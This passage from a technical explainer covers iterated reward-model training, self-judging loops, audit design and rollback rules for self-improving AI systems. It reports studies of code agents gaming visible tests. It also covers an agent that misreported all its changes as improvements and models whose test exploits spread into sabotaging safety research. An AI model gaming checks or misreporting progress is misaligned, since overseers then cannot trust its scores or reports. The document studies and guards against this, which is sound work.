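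Keeping all the comparisons gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so its advantage could come from quantity alone. But the option that used only the latest comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, even though it had 1,000 instructions' worth of data in every round. The main difference between rounds was which policy had written the labelled answers. This setting had only four seeds. The results favour keeping more old data than DeepSeekMath's 10%, if the developer can spare the training time.

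Fresh labels did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the latest policy, that policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When the policy was restarted each round, with comparisons sampled the same way, the gold reward kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost variety in the policy's outputs, which leaves almost nothing to select between, even with a perfect reward. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters steadily improved the average gold reward, but the worst seeds did not recover.

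The gold model labels more consistently than people would, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work with human labels. Renewing the reward signal has also helped outside language models. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes RLER, a method that refits a robot's reward model on the robot's own attempts between rounds. Two rounds raised success from 64% to 84% on one real manipulation task and from 60% to 86% on another. Success also rose with the reward model held fixed, but by 8 to 12 points less.

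### How resetting the reference hides distance

A small KL budget per round looks cautious, but its effect depends on which policy the budget counts from. Suppose outputs vary along one dimension and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the mean from m₁ to m₂, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{(m_2-m_1)^2}{2}$$

A budget of 0.5 nats allows a shift of one standard deviation. If every round uses the latest policy as its reference and pushes in the same direction, the shifts add up, and the divergence from the original policy grows with the square of the number of rounds.

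| Rounds | Shift in the mean | Sum of the budgets (nats) | Divergence from the original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 50.0 |

After four rounds of 0.5 nats each, the total is 8 nats, although the budgets add up to only 2. Best-of-N reaches 2 nats with 19 samples and 8 nats with about 8,100. If the true reward follows the best-of-N curve and peaks at 2 nats, a developer who adds up the budgets will think the loop has just reached the peak, when it has already lost the whole gain in true reward. Each of the four rounds can use only 0.125 nats if the total is to stay within 2.

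The budgets do add up if the rounds push in unrelated directions. For example, four perpendicular shifts of one standard deviation give a total of 2 nats. The ratio of total divergence to summed budgets is therefore a rough sign of whether renewing the reward has changed anything. After four rounds, a ratio near 4 suggests that training is still pushing the same way, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the new reward favours something different. Real policies aren't Gaussian, so the exact ratio means little.

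Resetting the reference can still be worthwhile if the developer separately caps the distance from the original model. The developer can measure that distance by running the original model over a sample of the current model's outputs and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

### Checks that don't learn from the policy

When the reward comes from running each new program against tests, the developer has no reward model to retrain. But tests that accept some incorrect programs will keep accepting them in every round. To renew this signal, the developer must write tests aimed at the programs the current policy produces, or add harder tasks once nearly every output passes.

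A proof checker has no such gaps for the formal statement it checks, though that statement may not capture what the developer wanted. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a stricter use of proofs, an automated gate that accepts an update to a system only with a valid proof that the update is an improvement. The gate never accepts a bad update, but for unrestricted programs it must fail to accept infinitely many good ones.

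A learned judge can also stay reliable without renewal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models, froze it and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the judge's predicted probabilities of correctness differed from the actual rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them did not widen during training. This is encouraging evidence against retraining on a fixed schedule. But 25,600 answers would cover only 50 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400-step run, so the judge was tested under comparatively little optimization pressure.

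### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model judge its own answers, hoping it would improve at both answering and judging. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. They used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one.

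The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.94% after the supervised stage, 15.38% after one round of self-judged training and 20.44% after two. Its grades also came to agree better with human rankings. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues expected the overall effect to saturate. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, which compared checkpoints on 253 validation examples to decide when to stop each round. The convergence theorem by Fu and colleagues doesn't cover this loop, because its reward is a grade.

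In later experiments, a third round could undo the gains. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama-3 model trained with a language model as judge had length-corrected win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over three rounds. A model trained with the paper's own method, which takes its reward from DPO's implicit scores, also got worse in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed.

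*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to prevent saturation by training the judge as well. The model graded each answer 11 times, compared pairs of its own gradings and learned to prefer the better ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% in four rounds, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding without judge training. This gap is limited evidence that judge training helped, because the judge was trained only in the first two rounds and almost all of the lead appeared in the fourth. After the third round, the two methods were just 0.6 points apart.

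Both versions also needed a correction for length, because the judge favoured long answers. When the model compared its own gradings, it favoured long gradings too. Another layer of judgment by the same model can therefore reproduce the bias it is supposed to remove.

A judge doesn't always deteriorate when its training data stay the same. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) added no new judging examples after the initial stage, and its models remained good at grading individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Checking a step may be easier than writing a solution, as in the Countdown test.

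### Training the judge on labels it didn't produce

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, kept a loop improving for ten rounds by renewing the judge with labels that don't depend on its own scores. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks on which a second model, the Solver, scores badly. The Solver then trains on those tasks. A separate reward model judges the answers and learns from two kinds of comparison:

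- The Solver's answer to a task should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer that the models assemble from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the Solver's answer in one attempt.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions. The Solver's answer beat the Challenger's in 87.9% of cases at first, and this share fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. The assembled answer won only 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round and fewer than half in each of the first three. Later it won about 70 to 80%. So for three rounds, most labels of the second kind trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. A developer who copies this design could leave those labels out until an outside check shows that most of them are right.

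The full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average scores by 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 11.2 on open-ended ones. A version with a frozen judge matched it for about three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points lower on the checkable tasks and 4.4 lower on the open-ended ones. Across both task types, the frozen judge produced about 70% of the total gain, and renewal produced the rest. The ten rounds contained only 150 Solver updates, and Chu and colleagues used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop. Their judge also began as an off-the-shelf reward model, so the system relied on outside preference data from the start.

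Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, report a less successful attempt to train both skills in one model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on rewards from unit tests. In one condition, they also trained the same adjustable parameters to compare programs and repair failed ones. Between the first and sixth rounds, that model's pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, but its score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. At the fifth round, its KL divergence from the original model was 34 times that of the model trained on test results alone.

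The drop on HumanEval is about four of 164 problems in a single run, which is within the margin of error. The difference in divergence is much clearer. Comparing programs also had only a twentieth of the weight of repairing them, and the reward came from the tests rather than the model's verdicts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that extra training tasks can disturb shared parameters than evidence that a judge drifts. Keeping the judge in a separate model, as in *J-Zero*, avoids that interference.

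Even a separate judge can drift along with its policy. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that the two can settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to notice. They cite the URPO study, in which self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

### When every accepted update makes the system worse

Developers also renew the system itself between rounds, using an automated gate to accept or reject each proposed update. Moser and colleagues proved that no such gate can accept every true improvement to an unrestricted program while rejecting every other change. Their proof builds a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Randomising the gate's decisions doesn't remove the problem, but the theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

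With a time limit and a finite list of proposals, a gate can reliably find updates that improve the *time-limited* score. A second result shows that this score can improve even as the system becomes able to solve fewer tasks. For example, a system might solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly to finish within the limit. Each update then makes the system fast at one task but gives up on another.

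| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update raises the time-limited score by one, so the gate accepts it, but lowers the true score by one. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. The theorem uses updates constructed by hand, so it doesn't show how often real training produces them. But a cap on output length could have the same effect if a policy learns to answer quickly and loses the ability to solve problems that need long reasoning.

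Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the fixed limit for each round but re-evaluating from time to time with a larger one. In the example, a check every two updates would reveal the loss after at most two tasks, if the larger limit gives the slow solutions time to finish. Each check should compare the current system with the original as well as the previous one, because each update loses so little. How fast the losses can grow when the system adapts to the schedule of checks is an open question.

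More time reveals only the losses that the time limit hides. The larger evaluation needs more tests if the score comes from three unit tests per program, and trusted labels if the score comes from a reward model.

### Do gains require an outside constraint or room to grow?

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-training lasts only if real consequences determine which data the model trains on. The researchers' agents, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote code to free up storage in simulated computer networks. Only attempts that gained space entered the training set. The researchers ran three series of 13 versions, training every version from the original model.

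| Training data for each version | Space gained per run, version 1 | Best version | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier rounds | 5.2 GB | 26.1 GB | 25.6 GB |
| The three latest rounds | 5.7 GB | 18.8 GB | 14.9 GB |
| The three best earlier rounds | 7.3 GB | 19.1 GB | 9.5 GB |

These averages come from three test runs each, and many of the intervals are wide. In the series that kept all its data, the first training round produced 63% of the total gain. The series that kept only its best rounds fell sharply at version 12 and stayed low at version 13. Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as continuing degradation, but both versions trained on data from the same three rounds, so version 13 is closer to a repeat of version 12 than to a further decline.

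An outside constraint therefore didn't prevent a collapse. It also doesn't make proxy optimisation impossible, although the paper claims it does, because freed storage is the true objective only for someone who wants storage. It didn't help as a proxy for programming ability, since single-attempt HumanEval scores fell from 77.6% to between 74.1% and 75.6%.

A different argument is that gains last only while the set of changes a system can make keeps growing. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) applies this to coding agents that repeatedly revise their work. If quality starts at V₀ and can't exceed a ceiling B, the gains from all rounds can't add up to more than B − V₀, so they must shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 40% success can gain 5 points a round for at most 12 rounds. Rewriting the tools and tests around a frozen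 model might raise the ceiling set by its current set-up, but expanding the set of possible changes doesn't by itself guarantee lasting gains.

The argument alone can't explain a plateau in a success rate, because a success rate stops at 100% however many new changes become possible. The cause is also unclear from the data. On 55 software issues, one Claude model's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over successive revisions, but solved issues could no longer improve and the remaining ones were harder. The amount of code changed also declined over 401 working sessions with AI, much as it did for human programmers before AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose holding the model fixed and varying only its tools, which would settle the cause, but they did not run this experiment.

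The training experiments suggest that neither condition is sufficient. In *J-Zero*, the Challenger kept supplying harder tasks even when the judge stayed frozen, but progress still levelled off. Wolf and colleagues supplied outside labels every round, and their gains flattened too. An outside constraint isn't strictly necessary over a few rounds, since self-rewarding models improved with few human labels beyond their initial data. The case for outside information is strongest in long runs, because a judge's uncorrected mistakes have more time to shape the policy.

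### When to relabel, retrain, reset or stop

The reward model needs to be checked against a small, newly labeled sample after every round, or sooner if the policy has moved quickly away from the original. About 200 trusted labels on fresh outputs are enough for a first check of the within-prompt covariance. If the covariance is still clearly positive, the current reward model can be used for another short round.

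A developer should retrain the reward model when the covariance is close to zero or negative. This requires new comparisons of current outputs, which the developer should add to the old ones. The developer should keep some of the new comparisons out of training and use them to test the old and new reward models. If the new one ranks them no better, another round would only optimize further for what the old one already rewarded, and the developer needs a different source of labels.

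Resetting the policy makes sense if its true reward has fallen below that of an earlier checkpoint or its outputs have become nearly identical. Restarting from the last good checkpoint requires the least retraining, but if that checkpoint's outputs also lack variety, the original model is a safer starting point. The new comparisons remain useful either way, because they train the reward model on the kinds of outputs the failed policy produced.

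Another round is worth running only if the expected gain justifies the labels needed to confirm it. With success rates near 50% and 200 independent labels per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 5 percentage points. For a 2-point gain to equal two standard errors, each checkpoint needs about 5,000 labels. Three rounds is a reasonable initial plan, given where progress slowed in the iterated RLHF and frozen-judge experiments, and a fourth should depend on a measured gain in the third.

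## Detecting degradation while the loop runs

To judge the third or fourth round by its measured gain, a developer has to start measuring in the first round. Training software can log the proxy reward, the diversity and length of the outputs, and the divergence from the original model at every step with little overhead. Measuring the true score and its agreement with the proxy requires trusted labels, so the developer usually does this once a round.

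| Signal | What it reveals | How early it warns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Whether training still moves the policy | At once if training breaks down, never if the policy is exploiting the proxy | Any fall in true reward that the proxy doesn't share |
| True score on a held-out audit | Whether the model is better than the original | Only after a fall larger than the sampling error | Anything the audit doesn't test |
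| Covariance of the two rewards on current outputs | Whether more training on this proxy should help | Before the fall, in principle | Rare outputs that the proxy badly overrates |
| Output diversity | Whether the loop still has different outputs to choose between | Possibly before a collapse, though the evidence is thin | Good outputs giving way to equally varied bad ones |
| Response length | Padding, cut-off answers and templates | As soon as the habit spreads | Exploits that leave the length unchanged |
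| KL divergence from the original model | How far the policy has moved in total | Early for gradual drift, but a sudden jump tends to come with the collapse | Whether the movement helped |

The covariance should warn first because it shrinks to zero before the true reward starts to fall.

Diversity is easier to misread. One way to measure it is the chance that two outputs for the same prompt agree. In the A/B/C example, this chance rises from 0.49 at the start to 0.63 at b = 2, then returns to 0.49 at b = 4, where the true reward has fallen to −0.58. Diversity recovers only because the harmful output C has replaced the useless output A.

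The developer should log the median output length and the share of outputs that hit the length limit, and compare the lengths of accepted and rejected outputs. If accepted outputs keep getting longer while the audit score stays flat, the proxy may be rewarding padding.

### Sizing the audit

Suppose the original model scores 70% and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If every checkpoint gets its own independently graded items, the number needed per checkpoint is

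$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.65\times0.35)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}370$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Auditing 200 items per checkpoint is enough for a first check of the covariance, but it has only a 19% chance of detecting this fall. An audit of that size reliably detects only falls of about 13 points or more.

Grading the same items at every checkpoint reduces the number, because an unusually easy or hard item then affects both scores. What matters is the share c of items whose verdict changes between the two checkpoints, in either direction:

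$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(c-0.05^2)}{0.05^2}$$

If 10% of items go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, c is 0.15 and about 460 items are enough. If c is 0.25, it takes about 780. If the two checkpoints' results on each item were independent, c would be 0.44 and the formula would give 1,370 again.

Some verdicts change even when the model hasn't, because sampling is random. Averaging the verdicts on several outputs per item reduces the noise. This takes little work if a strict program does the grading, but a lot if people do.

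Each extra check also increases the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent checks at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm in 40% of runs where nothing is wrong. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the total risk below 5%, but needs about 70% more items.

### When the audit becomes another proxy

A developer who reuses audit items to choose between checkpoints selects partly for luck on those items. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and any two differ on 15% of 460 items, the one with the highest audit score will, on average, look about 2.4 points better than it is. The bias grows if the developer also uses the audit to tune the learning rate, the filter or the prompts.

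Keeping two sets of items avoids most of this. The developer uses the first set for routine decisions and replaces part of it each round. The original model is scored on the new items too, because otherwise a change in the items' difficulty would look like a change in the model's ability. The developer does not use the second set until facing a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as releasing the model.

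### A collapse between two audits

Even a large audit can come too late. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, using REINFORCE, a policy gradient method without GRPO's normalisation. The reward was 1 if a program passed the grader and 0 otherwise. In one 200-step run, the larger model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% by about step 50 but was near zero by step 200.

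The main experiments chained ten campaigns of 20 steps each. The larger model's pass rate fell by an average of 17.6 points from its peak to the end of a campaign. About 78% of that fall came in a single step, and the collapse typically began around step 17, so an audit at the end of the campaign could only record the damage after it had happened.

Lin describes this collapse as over-optimisation, but the pass rate was itself the reward, so the proxy fell too. An oversized learning step could cause the same pattern. Either way, the developer could have seen the collapse in the reward curve without any labels.

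A KL penalty didn't prevent the degradation. After three campaigns of 50 steps, a run without a penalty ended at 22%, one with a fixed penalty at 8% and one with an increasing penalty at 0%. Lin then compared three remedies on the ten-campaign chains. Between campaigns, CARE uses a record of earlier ones to decide whether to repeat, shorten or reject a strategy. Early stopping ends each campaign three steps after the previous one's peak, within limits, and carries the peak checkpoint forward. The third remedy replaces REINFORCE with GRPO.

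| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Final pass rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO alone | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

The untrained model scored 25.0%, so on this evidence the remedies limited the damage but didn't improve the model overall. The exact scores are uncertain, though, because models trained for five campaigns without a remedy scored 12.3% on one held-out set and 41.5% on another. CARE clearly helped only at 3 billion parameters, where it raised the final pass rate from 4.9% to 9.5%.

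GRPO barely changed the fall within each campaign, but more of the progress carried over to the next. One of the three runs that combined GRPO with early stopping reached 65% in the seventh campaign and ended the tenth at zero. Lin suggests monitoring entropy, diversity and the gradient norm for an earlier warning, but did not test this.

### Agents that improve only the visible score

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, measured how often a loop improves only the visible score. Agents edited a program for 100 steps, running a public evaluation after each edit and building on promising versions, while the underlying model stayed fixed. A private evaluation then tested the resulting program in more realistic use.

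KernelBench tasks involve writing faster code for graphics processors. Their public score was the speed of one component, and their private score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. ALE-Bench contains problems such as scheduling and packing, with a few public test cases and a larger private set. The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

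| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

This definition can also count real improvements as hacking. If a component takes up 5% of training time, doubling its speed makes the whole only 2.6% faster, and measurement noise can hide a gain that small. The trend over time is more useful for monitoring. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

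The researchers also had the agents review their own history for signs of hacking. When the agents did this after each new best score, the average hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

An audit also needs different kinds of test from the proxy. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger programming tasks in which each visible test covered one feature and the hidden tests combined several. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but longer search did not close the gap between their visible and hidden test scores. In a separate case study, a C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a suite of over 900 valid programs, and adding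 more valid programs would not have revealed this fault.

Reward hacking can decrease as a loop runs longer. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), later generations of agents hacked less on kernel tasks, although the loop selected them for their scores on other tasks. The researchers could not tell which of the agents' changes were responsible.

### Loops that grade themselves

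An agent's own account of its progress is a poor substitute for an audit. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent could not reach calculated sign-ups from features such as page size and number of steps. They tested three gates for deciding whether to keep each change, with three runs per gate and six changes per run.

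| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Best sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files and edits | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times. The stronger model was more critical, but also rejected 38% of the real improvements. It wrongly accepted nothing when Park and Choi replaced the goal with a specification it could check in the files. A model can therefore judge well if the evidence is in the output, but not if it lies in how users respond.

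This pilot is small and uses one agent model, and its simulator penalised several edits that look sensible, so the size of the gaps may differ in other settings. The simulator was also a proxy, and it rewarded removing email verification, which the stronger model had rejected because it would inflate the count with unverified sign-ups.

Park and Choi began this work after watching an agent loop on a real website approve all 57 of its evaluated cycles over six weeks while visits and sign-ups stayed flat. The agent started shipping changes after an outside check took over. They had no comparison run under the old rule, so they can't tell how much of this shift the check caused.

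*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracks how far a model's answers drift from its original ones. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted average of changes in meaning (0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The loop stops if the index passes 0.44, if quality barely changes for three cycles, or if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high. Developers can also return to a saved checkpoint.

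They tested this on Qwen3-8B, which revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35.

Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same loop without monitoring, so their results can't show that the safeguards prevented any harm. Their paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. The index measures change of any kind, so correcting a wrong answer raises it too. They chose 63 tasks per subject to detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power, but the paired calculation above gives about 87.

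### Damage that the task score doesn't show

A model can keep its task score while getting worse in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit faulty coding tests during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of the mitigations that Anthropic tried. Inoculation prompting means telling the model in the training prompt that the exploit is acceptable, so that learning it doesn't teach the model to behave badly in general. This reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

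Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to do so. Inoculation prompting and closing the loopholes both kept misbehaviour low. They note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Closing the loopholes is the better remedy where possible, because a model trained with inoculation prompting still exploits the tests.

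Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A model's stated views are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after further training.

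Standard behaviour tests can miss the damage too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful answers and 20% insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked for the answer in a code template. They used supervised training, so the rates may differ after reinforcement learning. A developer should still run behaviour tests in the formats and with the tools used in training, as well as in ordinary chat. Even finding no misbehaviour in 300 transcripts would not rule out a rate of 1%.

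### Rolling back

Lin restarted training from three checkpoints in the 200-step run to test how much the choice of checkpoint matters. After 20 more steps, the pass rate was 81% from the step-50 checkpoint, 77% from step 100 and 0% from step 150. But the average rates over all 20 steps were 27%, 31% and 24%, so the difference between checkpoints depends heavily on the last reading. Rolling back is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for how much performance it recovers.

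Because most of a collapse can happen in one step, the developer should save checkpoints every few steps and set the alarm rule before the run starts. Lin applied one such rule to the recorded REINFORCE runs of the larger model, stopping after three consecutive declines of more than 2 points each. The peaks it found averaged 34.2%, but a peak score partly reflects luck, and early stopping in live training ended at 22.2%. The Model Collapse Step, when almost no rewards are correct any more, would be far too late to stop.

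The developer should run the first full audit at the stopping point estimated before training, and later audits should sometimes use a larger time or length limit. After returning to the last checkpoint with a clear audit gain, the developer has to change something before restarting, because the same settings would probably lead to the same failure.

If the audit is too small to distinguish a decline from no change, the developer should pause and grade more items before using this table.

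| Proxy reward | Audit score | Other signals | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Covariance clearly positive | Continue for another short round |
| Rising | Steady | Covariance positive, but diversity falling or divergence growing quickly | Lower the pressure with fewer steps, a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty |
| Rising | Steady | Covariance near zero or negative | Renew the reward with labels on current outputs |
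| Level | Steady | Nearly all outputs for a prompt earn the same reward | Renew the reward with stricter tests or harder prompts |
| Rising | Clearly lower | Any | Roll back, and renew the reward before restarting |
| Falling suddenly | Lower or not yet known | Often a jump in length or divergence | Roll back, and restart with a lower learning rate |
| Any | Steady or rising | More misbehaviour in behaviour tests | Roll back to before the exploit spread, and repair the reward |
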